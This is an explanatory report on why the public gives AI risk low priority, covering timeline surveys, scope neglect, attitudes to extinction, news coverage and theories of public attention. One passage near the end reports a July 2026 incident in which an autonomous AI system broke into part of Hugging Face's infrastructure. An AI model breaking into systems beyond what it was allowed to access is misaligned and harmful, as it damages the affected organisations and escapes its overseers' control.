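Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, compared its employees' expectations of AI with the American public's in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026). Among American adults, 39% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of Anthropic staff. More than half of the staff think that by then AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now, compared with 5% of American workers.

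*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that the 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in the samples largely agreed about what AI can do now. They disagreed about how it will develop, as one would expect if the public underestimates growth. However, the employees also get more out of AI. Among people who use it at work, 59% of the employees said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of other adults. The employees may expect more because they have seen more, or because people who expect a great deal from AI go to work for AI companies.

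Experts outside the companies tend to give later dates, at least for broad milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together these figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so a newspaper that reported "experts expect AGI by 2050" would overstate the forecast.

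At the other extreme, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human researchers than stop using its automated ones. Forecasters at Sentinel gave a median date of 2031 for AI that far surpasses the best human at every cognitive task.

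| Who | Milestone | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | 8-hour software tasks | 2028 |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | 8-hour software tasks | 2030 |
| American public (Forecasting Research Institute) | 8-hour software tasks | 2037 |
| Anthropic staff (Sacher and colleagues) | Nobel-level discovery | 91% say by 2030 |
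| American adults (Sacher and colleagues) | Nobel-level discovery | 39% say by 2030 |
| Sentinel | Far better than the best human at every cognitive task | 2031 |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Artificial general intelligence | 2047, if this century |
| AI experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Artificial general intelligence | 2050, if this century |

The public expects AI to arrive later than the people building it do, but 39% of American adults still expect a machine capable of Nobel-level discoveries within about four years. About 1% name technology of any kind as the country's main problem, so distance in time cannot explain why most of that 39% leave AI out of their answers. They may expect such a machine without fearing it, since a Nobel-level discovery sounds like good news.

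People may expect capable AI soon and extinction much later. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites two surveys from the 2000s in which most of those who thought humanity would die out put the date at least 500 years away. Those surveys long predate today's AI, though, and experts do not think serious harm is necessarily so distant. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), both experts and superforecasters considered a major harmful event caused by AI more likely than not by 2050.

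The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when they expect it sooner. In their survey experiment, *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, they randomly assigned American adults to read that experts expected human-level AI by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The nearer dates did little to raise people's worry about losing jobs or their support for policies such as retraining. The experiment concerned employment, not survival, and some people may not have believed a date as close as 2026. Still, if distance in time were the main reason for low concern, moving the date by three decades should have made an obvious difference.

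### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Concern should also depend on the size of a loss, but it often does not grow in proportion to the number of people or things harmed. This is called scope neglect. The standard example is a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, who asked people what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in uncovered ponds of waste oil. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The groups' average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

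Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues later suggested that people in all three groups imagined much the same thing, a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and based the amount they would pay on that image. The number of birds had almost no effect on the amount.

Critics have raised several objections to the study. The economist Michael Hanemann pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, all of which would have looked small to anyone who paid attention to the percentages. The oil company Exxon had paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, when it had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. Another economist, Richard Carson, reviewed similar surveys in 1997 and found that in most of them people did offer to pay more for a larger benefit.

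It would also be unreasonable to expect valuations to rise in strict proportion to the number of birds. A person who offers $80 for 2,000 birds is paying four cents a bird, and at that price 200,000 birds would cost her $8,000. She might also have meant the $80 as a donation to a good cause rather than a price for birds. It is reasonable to conclude that people's valuations rise with scale, but usually far more slowly than the numbers do.

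### Large numbers of deaths

The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that people feel strongly about one victim, but that the feeling does not grow with the number of victims and may even fade. He calls this psychic numbing, and has used it to explain why the public and governments have so often failed to act against genocide.

In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, participants thought a clean water programme that would save 4,500 Rwandan refugees was more worthwhile in a camp of 11,000 people than in one of 250,000. In another task, they said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer rose from 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people to 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

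Both results suggest that people pay attention to the proportion saved as well as the number. This makes it hard to predict how they will see human extinction, because eight billion deaths may be too large a number to feel but would also be the entire population.

Slovic's claim that a single victim moves people more than statistics has had mixed support. In 2007, Deborah Small, Loewenstein and Slovic found that people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions. A much larger replication in 2023 found no such difference. Evidence from genocide is hard to interpret, because governments have many reasons to stay out of foreign wars besides a lack of feeling.

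### Whether extinction seems uniquely bad

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a thought experiment that separates the number of deaths from the loss of the future. In a series of experiments based on it, Schubert and colleagues asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. As expected, most ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead is greater or smaller than the difference between 80% and 100% dead.

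At today's population, the first step kills about 6.4 billion people and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion, so the first is four times as large if we count only deaths. But humanity could recover from the first catastrophe and not from the second. Someone who cares enough about the future that extinction would cut off will therefore judge the second step to be larger, as Parfit did. Schubert and colleagues say that such a person finds extinction "uniquely bad".

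In their British sample, 213 of the 257 people who got the plain version gave the expected ranking, and only 50 of those (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. Others got one of four altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that if humanity survived, it would have a very long future free of war, crime and sadness. The table shows the share of people giving the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

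| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The pattern held up well when Schubert and colleagues repeated the study with Americans and students, except that in the American sample the difference between the sterility and plain versions was small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that people normally focus on the immediate deaths, but do so less when the victims are animals or when nobody dies.

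They also think that people neglect the long term unless someone mentions it. The reminder doubled the share in both countries, but it explicitly told participants that humanity would have no future if everyone died, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The version with a very good future also changed more than one thing. In it, humanity recovers fully from the 80% catastrophe and reaches the same paradise as if nothing had happened, which makes the first difference look smaller and the second look larger.

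Schubert and colleagues also gave the plain version to people who said reducing existential risk was the cause they cared about most. Of the 28 who gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. They may work on extinction risk because they hold this view, or they may have picked it up from reading Parfit and talking to each other.

People who choose the first difference are counting the deaths correctly, and whether they should also count people who do not exist yet is an ethical question, so their answer should not be classed as scope neglect. Their answer also cannot explain why voters rank AI below the cost of living. A catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity would be worse than any recession, so a voter who feared one from AI would have ample reason to put AI first, even if she saw little difference between that and extinction. The finding matters more for choices between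 catastrophes, such as a pandemic that many people would survive and an AI takeover that nobody would.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked directly about priorities instead of repeating the three-outcome comparison. When 185 Americans considered the subject on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When 251 others ranked it among eight issues, it came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It ranked above only transport and car crashes. The polls on AI show the same drop when people have to choose.

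The people Coleman and colleagues surveyed did not think extinction was a remote possibility. The median American put the chance at 5% within a century, and the median in a Chinese sample was 15%. But when asked how high the chance would have to be for extinction to become the top priority, the Americans gave a median of 30% and the Chinese respondents 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the size of the loss more vivid. They surveyed another 1,000 Americans and asked half of them to first consider a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This half then answered the same question about the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%.

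That is still very high judged by expected loss. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city. If someone would make the city the top priority only if its destruction were certain, then, counting deaths alone, they should make the world the top priority when its chance of destruction is one in 8,000, or 0.0125%. The median answer was 760 times higher.

The people who lowered their threshold still gave extinction about the same weight as everyone else when asked to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care and homelessness. In a further experiment, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a harm by its size, and most passed a test on it. The training did not change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

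So people may not set their priorities by combining the probability of a disaster with the size of the loss, even roughly. If they don't, correcting their beliefs about when a disaster might happen, how likely it is or how large it would be might barely change where they rank AI. However, the experiments were short and covered extinction in general. People might respond differently to a specific danger they had heard about for months.

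A feeling of helplessness does not seem to be the main reason, since 92% of Americans in one of the samples thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. Some of them, however, may have thought it could do only a little, or doubted that anyone knows what to do. Coleman and colleagues also suggest that people may see relieving existing suffering as more urgent than protecting the future, but they did not examine this closely.

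## How news coverage and competing issues set the public agenda

The experiments on extinction lasted minutes, while news coverage can keep reminding people of a danger for months. But reporters have far more to report about some hazards than others.

### What makes a hazard newsworthy

In 1965 the Norwegian researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed twelve qualities that help an event become news. Journalism researchers call such qualities news values. They include being big, unexpected, bad and easy to understand, happening quickly enough to fit between one edition and the next, and involving particular people, especially powerful ones.

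A plane crash has nearly all the features that make an event newsworthy, while heart disease, which kills far more people, has very few. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, and Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) points out that tomorrow's headline would therefore be the same as today's. The victims of a crash or a murder have names, faces and stories, which readers are more likely to click on. Publishers need those clicks, so they have a reason to run more such stories.

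An AI takeover has never happened, so there is no event to report. Reporters can cover people who discuss the possibility, but the open letters, forecasts and resignations in which they do so are irregular. Other AI news is easier to find. In SAN's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto observes that companies constantly release models, products and features that generate coverage. A product launch comes with a date, a press release and an executive to interview. A newspaper can therefore write about AI every day and seldom mention the risk of a takeover.

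### News coverage compared with deaths

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared the deaths reported in two newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts, with official death rates. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents did, but the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents as about diseases. Diseases also killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide, yet articles about homicide outnumbered articles about disease by about three to one. The pattern of coverage was much the same in both papers.

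Combs and Slovic then turned to the estimates that Lichtenstein and colleagues had collected for 41 causes of death. People tended to give higher estimates for the causes that newspapers covered more. *Medicine in the Popular Press* (Young, Norman and Humphreys, 2008) describes this correlation as strong and adds that the estimates had no correlation with actual deaths. The second claim can't be right, because people gave much higher estimates for the most common causes than for the rarest.

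The correlation does not show that newspapers caused people's errors, and Pachur's later analysis gives reason to doubt that they did. Combs and Slovic's study is therefore better evidence about what newspapers cover than about how that coverage affects readers.

News coverage still does not reflect how many people die from each cause. Our World in Data looked at 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023, and compared the deaths from each with its coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths from these causes but only 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism received more than half of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of the articles was 43 times its share of the deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

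The last figure rests on 16 deaths. Sixteen out of 2.35 million is about 0.0007%, and 18,000 times that is about 12%, which is the share of the paper's articles on these causes that concerned terrorism. But many of those articles must have been about other countries. Acisu (2025) explains in the methods notes to *Does the news reflect what we die from?* that the search also counted articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, and Hamas attacked Israel in 2023. The search terms for homicide included "shooting", "execution" and "killing", which also appear in war reports. Both ratios are therefore too high as measures of how newspapers treat American deaths. The neglect of heart disease and cancer is harder to attribute to the search method, because the search for those was also broad and still found little coverage.

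The three outlets differ in their politics, but their coverage was very similar. Repeating the search across more than 200 American news sources gave similar results, with somewhat more coverage of cancer and slightly less of terrorism.

Our World in Data does not argue that coverage should match deaths exactly. Such a rule would fail for rare catastrophes, because a newspaper that gave each hazard space in proportion to last year's deaths would never mention a catastrophe that had not happened yet. The taste for rare and dramatic events is the main reason newspapers cover unlikely disasters. It draws much more coverage to a hazard like terrorism, which strikes occasionally, than to one like an AI takeover, which is so far hypothetical.

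### Whether the news leads or follows

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important. The term comes from a 1972 paper by Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what the key issues were, and measured how much newspapers, magazines and television news covered each one. The voters' ranking of the issues was almost identical to the ranking by amount of coverage, with a correlation of 0.97.

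That number is less impressive than it looks. It covers only five main issues and combines the answers of the whole group, which hides disagreement, as averages do in the psychometric studies of dread. It also does not show what caused what. Editors may have covered the issues they knew their readers cared about, or editors and voters may have responded separately to the same events. In 1968, for example, people did not need newspaper coverage to think that the Vietnam War mattered.

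Most later evidence also leaves it unclear whether news coverage causes concern or concern leads people to the news. Our World in Data cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their families, compared with 10% of those who rarely got it. The news may have frightened them, or they may have looked for crime news because they were already frightened.

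A better approach accounts for how bad the problem really is. *Incidence of Online Health Information Search* (Liang and Scammon, 2013) used weekly flu data from 32 American states between 2004 and 2011. When newspapers published more about flu in a state, people there searched more often for flu shots and flu symptoms, even after the researchers accounted for how many patients had flu-like illness. It is therefore unlikely that newspapers and the public were both simply reacting to the disease, but editors may have published more because they noticed their readers' anxiety.

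An experiment can test whether news coverage raises public concern about an issue or follows it. In 1982 Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder published a study in which residents of New Haven, Connecticut, watched evening newscasts for several days without knowing that the researchers had edited them. Some saw extra stories about weaknesses in American defence. This group ranked defence sixth among eight national problems before the experiment and second afterwards. The study involved only a few dozen people, who had agreed to watch the news every day.

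The best causal evidence comes from a 2017 experiment by Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White. They persuaded 48 American news outlets, most of them small, to publish articles on agreed policy subjects at times the researchers chose at random. Because the timing was random, other news could not explain a consistent difference between weeks with the articles and weeks without them. Over the week after publication, Americans wrote more Twitter posts about the policy area, and the extra posts added up to about 63% of one ordinary day's total. That is a large effect for a handful of articles in mostly small outlets, though people can post about an issue without considering it the country's main problem.

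News coverage may also change how serious a hazard seems without changing how common people think it is. Young and colleagues asked 52 undergraduates about five infectious diseases that had been in the news, such as avian flu and anthrax, and five similar ones that had not, such as yellow fever and Lassa fever. On a ten-point scale of seriousness, the students rated the diseases in the news 7.8 on average and the others 6.7. But their estimates of how many people would catch each disease were nearly the same for both sets of diseases, about 25 in 1,000. Medical students showed the same pattern.

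When 12 other students read descriptions of the diseases without the names, they judged the little-known disease to be worse than the publicised one 78% of the time. Young and colleagues did not control what their participants had read, so a name like "anthrax" may sound frightening for reasons besides recent news. Still, the result fits Pachur's suggestion that the media may affect worry more than estimates of frequency.

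*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites several studies that found a sharp increase in AI coverage. Yet only about 1% of Americans name technology as the country's main problem when Gallup asks, fewer than might be expected if coverage can raise an issue's importance. Other subjects may still take up far more of the news. The content of AI coverage also matters, because a reader can see ten articles about new chatbots without learning about a national problem.

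### What AI news is about

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles that matched AI-related search terms and were published by news outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find the 16,312 that reported harm or possible harm from AI and to sort those harms into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

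| Harm | Share of articles reporting any AI harm |
|---|---|
| Economic harm, including lost jobs | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Loss of privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in about one in 14 of the articles on harm. Most of the collected articles reported no harm, so existential risk appeared in about 2.8% of all 42,853.

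These figures are approximate. GPT-4o found at least 70% of the relevant cases in each category the researchers kept, but human readers judged that in some of these categories, more than a third of the cases it picked out belonged elsewhere. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls. An error of a few percentage points would not change the finding that economic harm got several times as much coverage as extinction.

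A different set of categories can make safety look more prominent. In their six-country study, Allaham and colleagues found that 20% of American articles on AI harms mentioned "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category covers both machines that pursue their own goals and machines that don't work, so the figure is a poor measure of attention to loss of control. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common category in the American articles, at 37%, followed by malicious use at 31%.

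The American outlets also differed by political leaning. Right-wing outlets mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36% of their articles on AI harms, often to complain that chatbots favour the left. Left-wing outlets mentioned these harms in 25% of theirs, and worried about far-right material and wrongful arrests. The researchers did not find such politicised language in articles about system failures. If American opinion on AI eventually splits by party, as Kahan's theory suggests it might, the split seems more likely to begin over bias in chatbots than over loss of control.

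Commentators disagree about whether AI coverage is too gloomy. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* claims that dystopian depictions have far outweighed utopian ones, and cites a study of British headlines from early 2023. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews several studies and concludes that industry leads the coverage and critical voices do not dominate it. Part of the disagreement probably comes from comparing headlines with whole articles, since headlines have to attract readers and will seem more alarming. The period studied also matters. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports that coverage moved towards warnings and danger after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

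North American news outlets have covered AI less negatively than other subjects. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used AI models to judge the tone and implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 41% of the same outlets' articles on other subjects. In the other regions, 13% to 15% of the articles on AI were negative. The articles on other subjects were not quite a random sample of the news, because they had all come up in a search for "AI" before the researchers rejected them as being about something else.

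North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely than the others to imply a cautionary lesson, such as one about risk or regulation. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for each article's tone, and they conclude that a general habit of negative reporting explains most of it. But this adjustment may remove too much of the difference, because an article that takes a danger from AI seriously will naturally have a negative tone.

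The choice of people to quote also affects coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American dailies, found that the papers were generally cautious and wrote more about current uses and effects than about speculative futures. Their tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. Carma, which sells media monitoring, reports in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* that in 12,000 articles from 2025, the heads of OpenAI and of Elon Musk's companies together received 60% of the coverage given to AI leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who talks about risk more than most chief executives, received 4%. These figures count mentions, so they show how much of the coverage concerns a few famous people but not what anybody said.

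Fewer people speak up about long-term danger. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) looked at 74 articles in Sweden that experts, politicians and others had written about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, including many of the articles on long-term risk, while politicians and representatives of campaigning organisations wrote none on that subject. One person wrote all four articles by mathematicians, so in a small country a single determined professor can account for a noticeable part of the debate.

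Most of these samples end in 2024 or 2025. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Brumfiel, September 2026) reported surging fears that AI would wipe out humanity, so extinction might account for a much larger share of articles from autumn 2026.

### Competition for space

AI also competes with everything else in the news. In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk described newspapers, legislatures, courts and charitable foundations as "public arenas" in which social problems compete for attention. Each arena has a carrying capacity, which is the number of problems it can deal with at once. A newspaper has only so many reporters, and a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings. A problem can therefore lose attention because something else has taken its place, even if it is no less serious than before.

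Hilgartner and Bosk thought that dramatic problems compete best for attention, but that repetition makes them less dramatic. Someone who warns every month that AI might end humanity will need a new fact, speaker or dispute to get as much coverage as the first time. The arenas where problems compete, such as legislatures and the news media, also affect each other. Legislators hold hearings on what they read in the news, and journalists then report on the hearings, so a problem that gets attention in one arena often gets it in several.

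Hilgartner and Bosk's description of how attention works is plausible, but it predicts little by itself. It gives no way to calculate an arena's capacity or to tell beforehand which problem will get attention. Capacity is also not completely fixed, since a newspaper can hire a reporter to cover AI.

### Is there a finite pool of worry?

People's time and attention are limited too, and perhaps so is their capacity to worry. The psychologist Elke Weber and others have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one issue leaves less for others. If they are right, Americans' worry about prices and the war with Iran should reduce their worry about AI.

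A 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky points the other way. People who read a newspaper-style account of a death then gave higher estimates for many causes of death, including ones unrelated to the story. This suggests that the bad mood caused by reading about one danger makes other dangers seem greater.

Concern about climate change fell after the financial crisis of 2008, which seemed to support the idea that people have a finite pool of worry. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a stricter test, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry at a known time. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the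 fourth, about the effect on themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real.

When respondents had to say which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19. They split almost evenly on which was the bigger threat to the future of the United Kingdom.

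But people were talking about the climate much less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets. The share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Extra tweets on other subjects could have diluted the share, but they would have had to more than double the total number of tweets to cause the whole fall, and only 1.5% of tweets contained "covid".

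The British survey is a limited test of worry because it asked whether climate change was real and serious, and Sjöberg found that people can consider a danger serious without worrying about it. About a third of the original respondents also did not take part in the second survey. Large climate protests and the Australian bushfires took place in the 14 months between the surveys, and these might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues think this unlikely, because people who had heard of these events changed their views no differently from people who hadn't.

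In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) used surveys, tweets and news articles to study worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but they found limited evidence of a finite pool of worry.

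*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an early version of the study, used about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. The changes in survey responses were small. Each unit increase in the logarithm of daily COVID-19 cases was associated with a rise of 0.01 in climate worry, a fall of 0.01 in how much people thought about the climate and a rise of 0.06 in worry about jobs, according to the paper's supplement. Since people's own thoughts about the climate changed so little, the evidence for a finite pool of attention seems stronger for public discussion than for private thought.

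*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, calls the evidence for the finite pool of worry mixed and cites some studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic or armed conflicts.

If AI resembles climate change in this respect, competing issues would keep people from talking about it but wouldn't make them less worried when a pollster brings it up. American polls roughly fit this pattern. But the comparison may not hold, because worry about AI is much newer. Evensen and colleagues suspect that climate change had become a "permanent member" of people's worries after years of publicity. Limited attention also cannot explain why so few voters picked AI from Navigator Research's list.

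### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Different worries about AI may also compete for attention. A 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors thought fear of extinction got in the way of serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, describes similar complaints in the *Washington Post*.

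Other critics suspect an ulterior motive behind the idea of existential risk. El Louadi (2025) argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that it mainly serves to distract people from corporate surveillance and the concentration of computing power. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accuses the technology industry of persuading the press to spread doomsday stories with little connection to reality.

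Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether stories about existential risk from AI make the public care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

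The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
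| Their likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it is in the opposite direction to the critics' prediction. The −0.42 is the only result that supports the critics, but it narrowly missed significance and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. The published figures for that experiment imply a plausible range of about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Participants in the third experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

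*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats these results as proof that the distraction claim is false. The results are strong evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people indifferent to bias or lost jobs. But participants read the headlines once and answered immediately, while the critics are concerned with years of coverage. Participants could also rate every danger highly, so the results do not show which one they would put first.

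Critics also worry about how editors, officials and funders divide their limited space, time and money. In the news, coverage of extinction can't have displaced much between 2022 and 2024, when articles on economic harm outnumbered those on existential risk by more than three to one. Existential risk may have displaced more in government, where discussions of it in Downing Street and the White House preceded the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. To show that these fears crowded out attention to present harms, critics would need evidence that officials would otherwise have held a summit on jobs or discrimination, rather than no summit.

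## How accidents, warnings and messages change public attention

Public attention to a hazard jumps after an accident or a prominent warning, then usually falls as reporters run out of new facts. Governments sometimes close power stations after such a jump, but sometimes hardly anyone mentions the hazard a month later.

### How a small accident can have large effects

In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and five colleagues tried to explain why the public sometimes reacts strongly to risks that experts consider minor. Their social amplification framework begins with an event, such as an accident, a leaked report or a scientific finding. People who learn of the event pick out some of its features and pass these on as signals. The signals then go through "stations", which include scientists, reporters, officials, campaign groups and friends. Each station chooses what to repeat,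 leave out and emphasise, which changes both how much people hear and what they take it to mean. People then act on the version that reaches them. They may stop buying a product, sue its maker or demand a new law, and this can hurt companies and regions that had nothing to do with the event.

A radiation accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia caused alarm and economic losses well beyond the people it contaminated. In September 1987 scavengers took apart a radiotherapy machine from an abandoned clinic, and people handled the glowing caesium inside. Four of them died, and 249 people were found to be contaminated. About 112,000 people queued to be checked for contamination. Within two weeks the wholesale value of farm produce from the surrounding state fell by half, although nobody found any contamination in it.

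Slovic argued that an accident's wider effects depend on what it seems to reveal. A train crash may kill many people and have few wider effects, because people understand trains and don't conclude that other trains are about to crash. But a small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have large effects, because it suggests that the people in charge don't understand the technology either.

Stations can also make a risk seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, according to the Environmental Protection Agency. Yet it gets little attention. It has no smell, no company makes it, and no doctor can tell which patients it killed, so there is seldom an event to draw attention to it.

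Critics have long objected that the social amplification of risk framework describes public reactions better than it predicts them. A strong reaction counts as amplification and a weak one as attenuation, so no reaction could prove the framework wrong. Kasperson and colleagues offered it as a way to organise research, not as a finished theory, but that does not make it more useful for forecasting. The framework also assumes that there is a true level of risk for society to exaggerate or understate, and researchers have usually taken experts' estimates as that level. This is reasonable for radon, but experts disagree so widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe that nobody can say whether society has amplified or attenuated the risk.

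Renn and colleagues tested part of the framework by comparing 128 hazard events in the United States. They reported in 1992 that the number of people exposed to danger explained the public's reaction better than the number injured or killed. If so, a near miss that threatens a city could cause more alarm than an accident that kills ten workers.

### Focusing events and the issue-attention cycle

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden event that brings a neglected hazard to wide attention. Thomas Birkland, who did most to define the term, adds that the event must be fairly rare, must do harm or suggest greater harm to come, and must affect a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at about the same time. This gives campaigners an advantage, because officials have no time to prepare their own account first.

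Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded in 1997 that a disaster alone is not enough to make Congress focus on prevention. After earthquakes, Congress discussed prevention, partly because engineers and seismologists had proposals ready. No comparable group was promoting proposals after hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims.

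Many people have made proposals about AI, but there have been few AI disasters. The closest thing to a focusing event came in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026) describes how coverage of the breach widened from cybersecurity to systems that humans cannot control. The breach was sudden and unusual and suggested worse to come, though it directly harmed a company rather than a town.

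In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public attention to a problem rises and then tends to fade. In the first stage, only specialists worry about the problem. In the second, an event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving the problem. In the third, they gradually realise what a solution would cost, and in the fourth, their interest declines. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, although the agencies and programmes set up at the height of interest often survive.

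Downs thought an issue was likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it, many people benefited from the arrangements that caused it, and it was no longer exciting. Extinction through AI meets the first two conditions, since it has not happened and more than a billion people use AI.

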